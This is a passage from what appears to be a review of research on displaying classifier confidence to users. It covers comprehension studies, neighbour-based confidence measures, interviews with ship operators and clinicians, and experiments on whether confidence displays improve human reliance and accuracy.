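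That inference is valid because the classifier is a logistic regression, in which changing someone's occupation shifts the log-odds by the same amount whoever they are. The log-odds of earning less than $50,000 are 1.32 for the service job and 0.62 for the managerial job, a drop of 0.70. For the 25-year-olds, the log-odds start at a different level but drop by the same amount, so the occupations stay in the same order as long as the predicted label doesn't change.

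To imitate decisions in which mistakes have serious consequences, the researchers gave 1 point for a correct answer, deducted 2 for a wrong one, and gave 0 for "I don't have enough information to decide." Guessing among three people loses an average of 1 point per question, and answering raises a participant's expected score only if they have more than a two-thirds chance of being right. But the researchers paid everyone at least $7, plus 20 cents for each point above zero, so a participant with no idea of the answers lost no money by guessing.

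*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives the most detailed results. The table below shows the effect size r, which is 0 if two groups do equally well and 1 if everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect.

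| Comparison | Income data | Employee data |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: examples against control | r = 0.41, p = 0.005 | r = 0.85, p < 0.001 |
| Understanding: graph against control | r = 0.62, p < 0.001 | r = 0.87, p < 0.001 |
| Understanding: graph against examples | r = 0.23, p = 0.13 | r = 0.03, p = 0.86 |
| Trust: examples against control | r = 0.21, p < 0.001 | r = 0.34, p < 0.001 |
| Trust: graph against control | r = 0.51, p < 0.001 | r = 0.43, p < 0.001 |
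| Trust: graph against examples | r = 0.26, p < 0.05 | p = 0.10 |
| Satisfaction: graph against examples | r = 0.28, p < 0.001 | p = 0.06 |

Both displays clearly improved understanding, meaning people's ability to predict which label the classifier was most confident about. The graph did not improve understanding significantly more than the table of examples in either data set. It increased trust and satisfaction more than the table did in the income data, but the difference was not significant in the employee data.

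The control group saw no confidence values and had to guess how the classifier worked, while the other participants could often look up the answer. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a display of confidence values to compare cases, but it doesn't show how much of the gain in understanding came from the explanations and how much from seeing any confidence values.

The evidence on trust is weaker than the p-values suggest. With 30 people in each group, an effect of 0.21 would normally give a p-value of about 0.16. The published values would make sense if the analysis had treated each person's eight trust ratings as coming from eight different people, which exaggerates the evidence. If each person counted once and the effect sizes stayed the same, the examples' effect on trust would no longer be significant for the income data set, nor would the graph's advantage over the examples.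 The graph's effect compared with the control group would remain significant in both data sets.

The study also does not show that the extra trust was deserved. Its questions were about how confident the classifier was, so a participant could answer them all correctly without knowing whether any of the classifier's labels were right.

### How participants reasoned

After each question, participants wrote a short explanation of their choice. Le and colleagues sorted 1,112 of these explanations from the groups that saw a display by the kind of reasoning they contained. Some explanations contained more than one kind, so these totals count reasons and not answers:

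| Outcome | Income, examples | Income, graph | Employees, examples | Employees, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 249 (79%) | 297 (89%) | 258 (77%) | 285 (84%) |
| Wrong | 42 (13%) | 22 (7%) | 52 (15%) | 43 (13%) |
| Not enough information | 23 (7%) | 14 (4%) | 26 (8%) | 13 (4%) |

Participants who answered correctly usually reasoned in a way that suited the feature. For categories such as occupation, 92% of the correct reasons relied on looking up an example. For quantities such as working hours, 99% relied on a trend, such as confidence falling as the hours rise.

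In about half of the wrong reasons (78 of 159), the participant got the direction backwards, either by picking the person with the lowest confidence or by reversing a trend. The wording of the labels may be one cause. When the classifier predicts an income "lower than $50,000", anything that goes with high pay reduces its confidence. A participant who associates managers with high numbers might pick the manager, confusing confidence in the label with the size of the income. Similarly, someone glancing at "low risk, 90% confident" in a clinic might read it as a 90% risk.

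Another 60 wrong reasons assumed a straight-line trend where there was none. All came from the employee data, in which many categories were written as numbers. In one question, confidence peaked at job level 2, but a participant who had seen the table of examples thought it rose with job level. This mistake was less common with the graph (21 reasons) than with the examples (39), presumably because the graph made the peak visible.

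Eight wrong reasons came from people who looked for the nearest example instead of following a trend. In the employee data, the classifier was more confident that people would leave if their daily rate of pay was lower. The question offered daily rates of 200, 201 and 247. One participant saw that the example with the highest confidence had a rate of about 400, and chose 247 because it was the closest. Another 13 wrong reasons were due to small differences, such as the one between two occupations with confidence values of 93% and 91%.

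Some participants who declined to answer had good reason to. In the example groups, 21 of the reasons given were that the person in the table differed from the people in the question. One participant doubted that an example about a sales representative applied to a laboratory technician. It did, because the classifier was a logistic regression, but in a more flexible classifier the effect of pay could depend on the job.

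Participants, mostly those in the graph groups, also declined to extend a trend beyond the values they could see. Le and colleagues treat this as a problem with the display and advise designers to show every value that users will need. For an unfamiliar case such as C, however, a designer would want this caution, because the classifier extends its line far beyond the last known patient.

### What a lay reader would make of 57.8%

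The display for the 63-year-old shows the prediction "lower than $50,000" and a confidence score of 57.8%. Someone who knows nothing about margins would probably read this as a 57.8% chance that the prediction is right, not much better than a coin toss.

But a margin of 57.8% means a predicted probability of 78.9%, so the lay reader expects about 42 errors in 100 such predictions, while the predicted probability implies about 21.

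With two classes, this misreading always doubles the number of expected errors. If m is the margin, the reader expects to be wrong with probability 1 − m, while the classifier's estimate is (1 − m)/2. The table includes an example with a high margin from the 2022 version of the study:

| Displayed confidence (margin) | Predicted probability of the label | Errors in 100 the reader expects | Errors in 100 the classifier expects |
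|---|---|---|---|
| 91.5% | 95.8% | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| 57.8% | 78.9% | 42.2 | 21.1 |
| 42.1% | 71.1% | 57.9 | 29.0 |
| 30.1% | 65.1% | 69.9 | 35.0 |

At a margin of 91.5%, the mistake probably makes little difference. Below 50%, as with the manager's 30.1%, it reverses the meaning of the display, so the reader would reject a label she should accept, unless she has other evidence against it.

This is an inference, because the study had no question that could reveal whether participants misread the percentages. They only had to choose the highest of three confidence values. With two classes, a higher margin always means a higher predicted probability, so someone who misread every percentage could still get every answer right. The list of reasoning errors also doesn't cover what participants thought the percentage meant.

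Even a careful reader of the paper could be misled, because Le and colleagues introduce the confidence score as the chance that a prediction is correct, then mention other definitions before choosing the margin for their experiment. Asking lay people "Out of 100 predictions like this one, how many would you expect to be right?" would show how they interpret the score. If the classifier is calibrated, someone who understood the display would say about 79.

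### Testing percentages, frequencies and words

Neither experiment tested whether some ways of expressing confidence, such as "88%", "88 out of 100" or "likely", are easier to understand than others. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study saw no confidence value, and those in Le and colleagues' study saw only percentages.

Participants seem to have made mistakes about job levels because the categories were written as numbers, which suggested a scale. There were no such mistakes in the income data, where categories had names, so Le and colleagues advise designers to use text labels for categories. But the two data sets differed in other ways too. The advice also concerns the features of a case and doesn't address how to present confidence.

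The format with answerable and unanswerable statements would work well for such a comparison. Here is how it might apply to case A, the fairly clear positive from the two-feature classifier:

| What the user sees | Statement to judge | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "88% positive" | The classifier gives this case a 12% chance of being negative. | True |
| "Confidence: 76%" | The classifier gives this label a 24% chance of being wrong. | Cannot infer |
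| "88 out of 100 cases with this score are positive" | 88 out of 100 people of this patient's age are positive. | Cannot infer |
| "Likely" | The classifier gives this label at least an 80% chance of being right. | Cannot infer |
| "1.0 from the boundary" | The label is more likely to be right than wrong. | Cannot infer |

The statement about "Confidence: 76%" would show whether people confuse a margin with a probability, which is easy to do with the 57.8% display because its number isn't labelled as either. People could answer the statement about "likely" if the display gave its cut-offs. Researchers could then test whether the added detail helped people or just gave them more to misread.

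A fair test would need several statements for each format. Xuan and colleagues gave each participant one answerable and one unanswerable statement per explanation, so a single confusing sentence could have distorted a result. They found no significant difference between the true and false versions of the answerable statements, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had no such check for the unanswerable ones. More answerable statements, where "cannot infer" is wrong, would also help distinguish people who recognise a display's limits from people who choose "cannot infer" whenever they are unsure.

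### From reading a display to making a decision

A comprehension test can show that a display gives people a false belief, but not how much harm that belief does, because the harm depends on the decision people are making.

Suppose the clinic uses the earlier cut-off of 30% and a doctor sees only margins. Case A appears as "positive, confidence 76%" and case B as "positive, confidence 20%". She reads both numbers as the chance that the patient is ill. This doesn't change her decision about A, because 76% and the classifier's actual estimate of 88% are both above the cut-off. But she sends B home because 20% is below it, although the classifier's estimate is 60%. A comprehension test would count both misreadings as the same mistake, although only the second would harm a patient.

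To judge participants' decisions, researchers need to know what the best decision was. Hullman and colleagues (2025) argue that a decision problem is well defined only if there is a best response to the information participants received. In the clinic, identifying that response requires knowing the patient's chance of illness and how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether a doctor who calls back a patient with a 40% chance of illness is making a mistake or being sensibly careful. Neither comprehension study needed to specify it, because the right answers depended only on the explanation or the classifier.

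Reading a confidence display correctly doesn't guarantee a good decision. A doctor may know what "60%" means and still treat it as close to certain, or ignore it because she trusts her own judgement more. Similarly, in Nizri and colleagues' 2025 study, calibration alone did not align people's decisions with the model's predictions.

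## Interviews and surveys: what people say they want from a confidence value

Designers can also ask people what they want from a confidence value. Researchers at TNO, an independent Dutch research organisation, did this while developing an assistant for ship operators. An autopilot holds the ship in place, for example beside an oil rig, and the assistant uses a neural network to predict whether the ship is about to drift. The operator must then decide whether he can safely leave his workstation. If a tanker drifts and breaks its connection to the rig, it can spill large amounts of oil, so he needs to know when to doubt the prediction.

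### Four properties of a confidence measure

Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, argued that a confidence measure should have four properties, and that the usual measures lack some of them:

| Property | Requirement | Softmax | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Confidence is high when the advice is right and low when it is wrong | Yes | Yes |
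| Predictable | Confidence rises or falls steadily as evidence for or against the advice grows | No | Yes |
| Transparent | Users can understand how the program calculates it | No | No |
| Explainable | The program can give reasons for a single value | No | No |

They call softmax values unpredictable because a small change to a case can make the value jump up or down. This complaint is fair for neural networks but not for softmax itself, because logistic regression uses the two-class form of softmax, and its probability rises steadily as a case moves directly away from the boundary.

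Platt scaling, which fits a curve to a classifier's scores, does better on predictability. But it is meant to prepare scores for further processing, and it doesn't explain them. A doctor who asked why a patient got 67% would learn only that the curve converts that patient's score to 67%.

Both methods get a "yes" for accuracy, which is generous given how confident a network can be about unfamiliar images.

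The comparison leaves out distance from the boundary. With a straight boundary, distance is predictable, and a program can explain a single value by showing what would have to change. The main weakness of distance is its accuracy, as case C showed.

### Counting similar past cases

Van der Waa and colleagues' alternative imitates a person who recalls similar situations and how they turned out. The simplest version has four steps:

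1. Keep a memory of past cases with known answers. When a new one arrives, drop the oldest.
2. Find the k cases in the memory that are most similar to the current case.
3. Count how many of them support the decision, meaning that their true label matches it, and how many do not.
4. Subtract the second count from the first and divide by k.

confidence = (supporting cases − opposing cases)/k

Suppose the classifier labels Anna "high risk" and k is 10. If eight of the ten most similar past patients fell ill and two stayed well, the confidence is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. An even split gives 0. If only two of the ten had fallen ill, the confidence would be −0.6, meaning the label is probably wrong.

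A value of 0.6 means that 80% of the similar patients support the label, not that the label has a 60% chance of being right. The margin of confidence can be misread in the same way, and it uses the same arithmetic (2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6). Van der Waa and colleagues suggest explaining a value by giving the confidence followed by the two counts. For Anna, the message would put "0.6 confident" next to "8 of 10 cases", and she might well wonder why the numbers differ.

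An earlier version, from *ICM* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018), avoids this by running from 0 to 1. It also gives closer cases more weight:

confidence = total weight of supporting cases / total weight of all cases

A case at distance d has the weight exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With σ = 1, a patient at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 0.88 and one at a distance of 2 has a weight of 0.14. Suppose Anna's eight supporting patients are all at a distance of 2 and the two opposing ones are at 0.5. Her confidence is then 0.38, instead of the 0.8 that equal weights would give, because the two patients most like her stayed well.

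Both versions depend on how the program measures similarity. Changing the units can change which patients count as nearest, just as it changes the distance from the boundary. Van der Waa and colleagues note that a more complex measure of similarity may be more accurate but harder for users to follow.

Both versions fail on case C, which lies far from every known patient. If the ten nearest patients are all positive, the simple count gives C a confidence of 1, the highest possible value. Weighting doesn't help, because the formula divides by the total weight, so even when every weight is tiny, only their relative sizes matter. With σ = 1, C's confidence is still almost exactly 1, because the negative patients are even farther away. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and Neerincx (2018) state in *The design and validation of an intuitive confidence measure* that the confidence is unknown or uniform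 when there are no similar past cases. The formula doesn't produce this result by itself, so a designer would have to limit how far away a "similar" case may be.

### Tests on heart patients and handwritten digits

For the main data tests, van der Waa and colleagues used a refined version of their measure that weights the neighbours and adjusts the weights to the neighbours' typical distance. They compared it with the confidence values of three classifiers: an SVM with Platt scaling, a neural network with softmax, and a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the label. One data set described 303 heart patients by four features, and the other contained 1,797 handwritten digits. Over ten runs on each data set, the new measure did about as well as the classifiers' own values.

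This result is weaker than it sounds because the measure ignored how far the confidence value was from zero. It scored a point if the value was zero or higher and the label was right, or if the value was below zero and the label was wrong. A value of 0.01 therefore counted as much as a value of 1, and the test can't show whether labels with a confidence of 0.6 are right 80% of the time. A program that always reported full confidence would have scored the same as the classifier's accuracy, which was between 97% and 99% on the digits, so a high score there proves little. The heart data were a harder test, since the classifiers were right only 74% to 78% of the time.

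The 2018 tests compared the neighbour-based measure with a method that used logistic regression to estimate, from the margin of confidence, whether the label was right. The neighbour-based measure scored higher on four artificial data sets and on simulated data from a drifting ship.

But the ship results have the same problem. The network in *ICM* predicted drift correctly 96.59% of the time, while the confidence measure was 87% accurate on the ship task, according to the 2020 paper. If both figures refer to the same network, always reporting full confidence would have scored better than the measure did.

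### What the ship operators preferred

The 2020 paper summarises interviews with ship operators but does not give the number of operators. Van der Waa and colleagues' 2018 workshop paper, which appears to describe the same interviews, reports five. All were potential users of the assistant, and none knew anything about machine learning.

The operators first used a simulation in which the assistant gave predictions with a numerical confidence value. The researchers then explained three ways of calculating this value: the softmax output, comparison with similar past cases, and a second model trained to estimate whether the first one is right. The operators rated their own understanding of each method from 1 to 4 and explained it in their own words. The experiment's supervisor and a machine-learning expert also rated the operators' understanding.

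Two of the five saw no use for a confidence value and thought that predictions should always be correct or else not appear. The demand that incorrect predictions not appear resembles NIST's knowledge-limits principle, which a system can also satisfy without displaying a number.

All five participants thought they understood every method at least at a basic level. The supervisor and the expert disagreed about softmax and the second model. The operators had trouble understanding that a model can learn something and store it in parameters, but they could easily connect a confidence value to past situations. Only one person could not follow the written explanation of the neighbour-based measure.

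Yet three of the five ended up leaning towards the second model, which nearly all of them had misunderstood as a mixture of past cases and a probability. When they explained a confidence value themselves, they reasoned from past cases.

The 2020 summary differs on which method the operators preferred. There, they understood the neighbour-based measure best but preferred softmax, and the third method was Platt scaling. They explained that estimating confidence is difficult in their work, so they expected a good measure to be very complex. Some wanted to combine past cases with softmax because past cases alone seemed too simple to be accurate. The two papers may be reporting answers from different points in the interviews, but in both, the operators understood one method best and preferred another.

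The operators' preference also depended on the question. When the researchers showed them realistic situations with an explanation from each method, they preferred, on average, the explanations that referred to past cases. They seem to have wanted a complicated calculation explained simply.

Five people are too few to estimate what percentage of operators share these views. If three of five prefer a method, the share in the whole profession could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The interviews also tested whether operators understood how each method works, but an operator could explain the neighbour count correctly and still read 0.6 as a 60% chance that the classifier is right.

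### Forty people and an imaginary car

In 2020, van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 40 people online to get numbers from a larger group, paying each person $0.45. Participants imagined that they had owned a self-driving car for several years. On a familiar road, the car advised them to switch on automatic driving and displayed a high confidence value.

Participants first rated how important three things would be in deciding whether to follow the car's advice. They rated all three highly, but they rated past experience with the advice and predictions about conditions such as the weather above understanding how the car calculates its confidence. The researchers consider this understanding, or transparency, an essential one of their four properties, yet participants rated it lowest of the three.

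They then ranked five versions of the advice. Two came out on top, with no significant difference between them:

- a general summary of the car's past experience in similar situations;
- the features of the current situation that played a role.

Predicted future conditions ranked lower, as did a version that added one specific past experience to the general summary. Advice with no extra information came last. With ten pairwise comparisons, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The preference for the general summary over the version with a specific example (p = 0.001) would remain significant even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

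The paper's conclusion nevertheless states that participants especially liked explanations that highlight specific experiences, which is the opposite of what its rankings show. Van der Waa and colleagues give a better account in the discussion section, where they suggest that people may have disliked the specific example because it described a time when the car's advice was wrong. They suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The longer message may also have put people off, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

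If people do dislike hearing about failures, a designer who follows their preferences will remove the information they most need to avoid over-reliance. Van der Waa and colleagues advise against this and recommend showing both supporting and contradicting cases.

The survey did not ask whether people wanted a confidence value or which form it should take. Participants also never had to trust a real car. People ranking explanations at a desk have no time pressure and nothing at risk, and they might want something quite different when travelling at 100 kilometres an hour.

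### A confidence bar on medical articles

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, interviewed people immediately after they had used a confidence display for a real task. The thirty participants all had or were working towards a graduate degree in a technical or scientific field. Each read 24 summaries of medical articles and decided whether a logistic regression had assigned each article the right topic, such as "surgery".

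For half the articles, participants saw the predicted probability of the topic as a coloured bar from 0% to 100%, with the number inside. They could also highlight the sentences that had most influenced the classifier. Because the two features always appeared together, the study can't separate their effects on performance.

With the features, participants felt more confident in their decisions (5.17 against 3.70 on a seven-point scale) and found the predictions easier to understand (5.33 against 3.28). But they took about 15 seconds longer per article, and the difference in accuracy (63% with the features against 60% without) was not statistically significant.

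The interviews help explain why. Three participants seem to have read 50% as "somewhat confident", even though participants had been told in a video before the task that a value near 50% meant the system was highly unsure. The bar may have encouraged this reading, since it was still half full at the classifier's lowest possible confidence.

Eight participants had trouble interpreting the values. One could tell 95% from 60% but didn't know how to interpret a difference of one percentage point. Eighteen struggled with borderline articles, where the confidence bar was near 50% and few sentences were highlighted. They said the system gave them almost no help, though a value near 50% was a correct sign that they should rely on their own reading.

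Twenty-one participants used the bar to form a first impression of an article before reading it, and a high value led them to expect an easy decision. Eighteen used the bar to check a decision they had already made. This check was not fully independent, because participants and the classifier often relied on the same keywords. When an article mentioned a topic only as an idea for future research, both could make the same mistake, and a high value then made the participant more confident in the wrong decision.

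Low values also caused errors, with two participants rejecting correct topics only because the value was close to 60%. This fits a breast-cancer experiment, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), where low displayed confidence reduced reported trust and high confidence did not significantly raise it.

The display was also badly calibrated for this task. Qu and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong topics, so half the labels were right, but every displayed value was above 50%. A participant who trusted those values would have agreed with the labels too often. The study is therefore better evidence of how people interpret a confidence bar than of how much a well-calibrated one would help them.

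### What clinicians ask for

In interviews, clinicians often ask for a confidence value, but they want to be able to read it almost instantly. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, six clinicians wanted to know how certain a prediction was and whether it might be biased. One doctor asked for "shades of confidence", perhaps with confidence intervals, instead of a bare score. Five clinicians wanted clear graphics with minimal text that they could take in at a glance, and three wanted colour coding. A three-colour traffic light is quick to read but can show only three levels of confidence.

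*Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) reports a survey of 42 nurses who looked at graphs from a system that predicts infections in people living at home. They had mixed views of the prediction alone and disliked a simple version of its intervals, which they found unclear and of little clinical value. One nurse said a calibrated version could help her decide whether to order a urine test if she knew more about its accuracy. Another wanted to see the factors behind the prediction.

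A third nurse would have been more inclined to use the system for diagnosis if the range had been narrower. A designer could narrow it by accepting that it will miss the true value more often. But the nurse presumably wanted a more certain prediction, which a change to the display can't provide.

In *AISIM*, a study of an ultrasound assistant, one doctor wanted to remove the list of the three most likely findings because it made them hesitate. Google PAIR, by contrast, considers such lists especially useful when confidence is low. If the second finding is almost as likely as the first, the designer should want the doctor to hesitate somewhat.

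Two studies from 2026 show that clinicians' impressions can differ greatly from their performance. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which may partly explain the experts' errors. The study did not compare them with experts who saw no score.

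The researchers then added explanations of the uncertainty. In four instances, the experts said their confidence rose because the explanation matched their own reasons for being unsure. However, an explanation can match an expert's reasons even when both are wrong.

The other study, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), was about explanations more broadly. The 16 clinicians became significantly more confident in their decisions when they used the system, but not significantly more accurate. Qu and colleagues had found the same pattern three years earlier.

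### Accounts from everyday use

The nearest evidence from everyday use concerns tools that help doctors read X-rays, and it describes the doctors' own confidence, not a displayed confidence value. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, 54 of 56 users of a fracture-detection tool said it made them more confident when it found a fracture. When it found none, 32 said it made them more confident and 21 disagreed.

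Users may be right to treat "fracture" and "no fracture" answers differently, depending on how often the tool misses a fracture and how often it raises a false alarm. A separate confidence value for "no fracture" might help them, but the survey didn't test one. The survey also relied on users' own reports, so it can't show whether they were more confident in the right cases.

The doctor's own skill may matter more than confidence in the tool. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of a program that flags abnormal chest X-rays, doctors who felt less able to read the images preferred to wait for the radiologist's report. One worried about the legal consequences of acting on her own reading and the program's output.

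None of these studies reports observing people using a confidence display in their daily work, so it is unclear whether experience would correct the misunderstandings found in the interviews. An operator who sees hundreds of predictions, and learns each time whether the ship drifted, might work out how reliable a prediction with a confidence of 0.6 is, or might equally stop looking at the number.

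## Controlled experiments on reliance: do people follow the right decisions, and does accuracy rise?

An experiment can give people some experience with a system in half an hour by telling them, after every decision, whether they and the system were right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy did this in their 2020 study, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Participants learned to follow the model more when its confidence was high, but their decisions did not become more accurate.

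### Forty incomes, "correct N times out of 10"

The researchers recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read profiles from the 1994 US census and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight features, such as age, occupation and marital status. Next to each feature, participants saw how many in ten people with that value earned more than $50,000, which gave them some of the background an expert would have.

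Participants completed 20 practice profiles, then 40 that counted. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw information from the model, and chose between their answer and the model's. They then learned which answer was right. They were paid a fixed $3, plus 5 cents for each correct final answer, and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

Three things varied, which made eight conditions with nine people in each:

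- whether participants saw the model's confidence;
- whether they saw its prediction or had to accept or refuse it blind;
- whether the model used all eight features or lacked marital status, which participants could still see.

Participants saw the model's predicted probability for the more likely answer, worded as a frequency. They read that the model's prediction was "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that the model's probabilities closely matched actual outcomes, so the display was broadly accurate. But they rounded N to a whole number, so any probability of 95% or more appeared as "10 times out of 10", which implied certainty even when the probability was below 100%.

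Each participant saw eight profiles from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. The model was right about 75% of the time on this mix, as a calibrated model should be. It was right 84% of the time on ordinary census profiles, so participants saw many more borderline cases than a normal user would.

### Better-timed switching

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy measured trust by how often participants took the model's answer. When the prediction was visible, the researchers counted only the profiles on which the participant had first disagreed with it.

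Participants who were not shown the model's confidence switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. They had not learned from feedback on 60 profiles to recognise the cases where the model was weak. Those who saw the confidence switched much more often when it was above 80%, and seemed to switch a little less when it was below 60%. The effect of showing confidence depended on the confidence level (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001 for the interaction). This pattern appeared even among people who could not see the model's answer before switching to it.

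Designers hope for this kind of trust calibration, and the researchers expected it to make the final answers more accurate. However, final accuracy did not differ significantly with and without the confidence display. People working alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. People who used the model were no more accurate than the model alone, even where its confidence was low.

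### The same cases were hard for both

The researchers' explanation is that people and model struggled with the same profiles. People were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, although the gap was smaller where the model was unsure. The table illustrates this with invented accuracies for a person who is right 65% of the time overall:

| Model's confidence | Model is right | Person is right |
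|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 52% |
| 60–70% | 65% | 58% |
| 70–80% | 75% | 65% |
| 80–90% | 85% | 72% |
| 90–100% | 95% | 78% |
| Average | 75% | 65% |

Someone who always follows the model is right 75% of the time. Someone who follows it only when its confidence is above 70%, and otherwise trusts her own judgement, is right 73% of the time, even though the display seems to encourage this strategy. When there are two possible answers, a prediction made with 55% confidence is still more likely to be right than the opposite answer, unless the person has information that the model lacks.

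Suppose instead that she did know something and was right about 75% of the profiles in the lowest band. If she used her own judgement there and followed the model everywhere else, she would be right 79% of the time, more often than she or the model would be alone.

When the model was very confident, people had usually reached the same answer already, so there was little for the display to correct.

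The condition without marital status was meant to give participants knowledge that the model lacked. But removing this feature lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point, from 84% to 83%, so participants had little to add.

The experiment could also have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points. Even if all participants had been equally skilled, chance would typically have moved the difference between two groups of 36 people by about 1.7 points.

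A wide gap in skill between people and the model produces the opposite result. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy discuss a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which people alone were right 51% of the time and the model 87%. Showing people more information about the model made their final answers more accurate, but they also accepted more of its wrong predictions. When a model is that much better, anything that makes people follow it more will raise accuracy, whether or not they can tell its right predictions from its wrong ones.

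### A chart that contained the score

In a second experiment, nine new participants saw an explanation instead of a confidence value. The explanation was a bar chart showing how strongly each feature pointed to an income above $50,000 (orange bars) or below it (blue bars). The researchers compared these participants with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen the prediction and its confidence and one that had seen only the prediction. All three groups used the full model.

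Participants who saw the explanation switched about as often when the model was unsure as when it was sure, as did those who saw only the prediction. Their final answers were no more accurate than those of the prediction-only group, and if anything slightly less so.

This part of the study comes closest to a distance display. The total length of the orange bars minus that of the blue bars works like a score, and a difference near zero means the profile lies near the decision boundary. Participants could therefore spot a close decision, but only by adding up the bars by eye. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suspect that people looked instead at whether the longest bars made sense. Being married was a plausible reason for predicting a high income, and it often topped the chart whether or not the model was confident.

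Nine people are too few to conclude that such charts never work. The published p-value for the comparison between the explanation and the confidence display (p < .001) also looks too small. Given the overall result for these 27 people (F(2,24) = 4.17), no difference between two of the groups could have a p-value below about .008. The follow-up test probably counted several measurements from one person as if they came from different people.

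### Three classifiers, from poor to good

In a later experiment, it also mattered whether the classifier was better than its user. For *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 crowd workers to each sort 192 noisy photographs into 16 classes, such as "bear" and "oven". Each person worked with one of three classifiers. Classifier A was less accurate than the average person, B about as accurate, and C more accurate.

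Participants first gave their own answer and then saw the classifier's. For 66 of them, the screen showed all 16 class names shaded in green, darker for a higher predicted probability, with a colour key below. The other 69 saw only the top class, always in the same green. The first group therefore saw the runner-up classes as well as the confidence, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

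| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer with shading | Odds of switching answers with shading |
|---|---|---|
| A (worse than people) | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| B (about equal) | No significant difference | 41% higher |
| C (better than people) | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These odds mean that if 70 out of 100 final answers were right without the shading, about 64 would be right with it for classifier A and 73 for classifier C.

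With classifier C, people changed their answers less often and were right more often, so they must have chosen better when to change. The decrease in changes occurred mainly when they were already sure of their answers. With classifier A, the shading led people to change their answers more often, although the classifier was less accurate than they were.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that calibration could explain the harm. Classifier A was the worst calibrated of the three as well as the least accurate, so its dark green labels may have misled people. The experiment can't separate the effects of poor accuracy and poor calibration because it didn't include a classifier that was often wrong but well calibrated.

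The gain with classifier C is less certain than its p-value (below .02) implies. The 41 people who used it made 7,872 decisions, and the published margin of error is about the size expected if each decision had come from a different person, so the true margin is probably wider.

### A preferred display that changed little

A 2021 study shows how far preference and behaviour can diverge. Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, had 74 people, mostly university students, check a classifier's labels for 160 images. Everyone used four versions of the screen, for 40 images each:

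| Version | What participants saw | Average trust (0–100) | Labels accepted | Chose it as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Label only | 44.7 | 46.2% | 7% |
| Colour | Label in red, yellow or green for low, medium or high confidence | 45.6 | 45.3% | 17% |
| Number | Confidence as a percentage | 47.5 | 46.2% | 26% |
| Graph | Bars for the five most probable labels | 45.3 | 47.3% | 50% |

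Most participants (93%) preferred a version that showed confidence, but their trust did not differ significantly between the versions (p = .18). This does not necessarily mean that showing confidence failed, because the researchers had chosen the images so that half the labels were wrong.

Ingram and colleagues also found no sign that seeing the classifier's confidence led participants to accept more of the right labels or fewer of the wrong ones, although participants spent almost three seconds longer on each image with the graph than with the label alone.

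The task may have left little room for improvement. When the image was clear, participants accepted 87% of right labels and only 7% of wrong ones, since they could see for themselves whether it showed a boat. When the researchers had cropped and blurred the image, participants accepted 60% of right labels and 31% of wrong ones. Showing confidence could have helped there, but again it made no detectable difference. Participants may also have learned to ignore whatever the classifier displayed, because it was wrong half the time.

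### A "confidence score" for familiarity

Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, showed people a CONFIDENCE SCORE from 0 to 100 that measured how closely an input resembled the training data, rather than the chance that its label was right. They based the score on programs for detecting unfamiliar cases, one of which measures how far an input lies from the typical training case of the nearest class, allowing for how much the cases in that class vary. They rescaled the results so that about 95% of familiar inputs scored 90 or more.

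This is almost the reverse of distance from the boundary. The borderline case B would probably score above 90, while the unfamiliar case C should score close to zero. The reliability score in the 2026 skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues uses the same idea.

In the experiment, 192 crowd workers looked at results from three health apps, which analysed skin images, lung sounds and the movements of people who might have Parkinson's disease. Each person judged 24 results, half of them with the score. They said how much they trusted each result and whether they would base a medical decision on it.

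High scores raised participants' trust in a result and low scores lowered it. The effect was moderate for trust (r = 0.39) and small for willingness to act (r = 0.18). The results were hypothetical, so the experiment measured what participants said they would do, not whether their decisions would have been correct.

Park and colleagues also report that participants learned which inputs would get high scores. After each set of results, participants were shown five examples and picked the ones they expected to score highly, and their choices overlapped with the correct ones by 64% to 75%. But nobody took this test before seeing the scores, so some of the overlap may reflect what participants could already guess. Most people would guess without training, for example, that a skin-cancer app can't do much with a photograph of a face.

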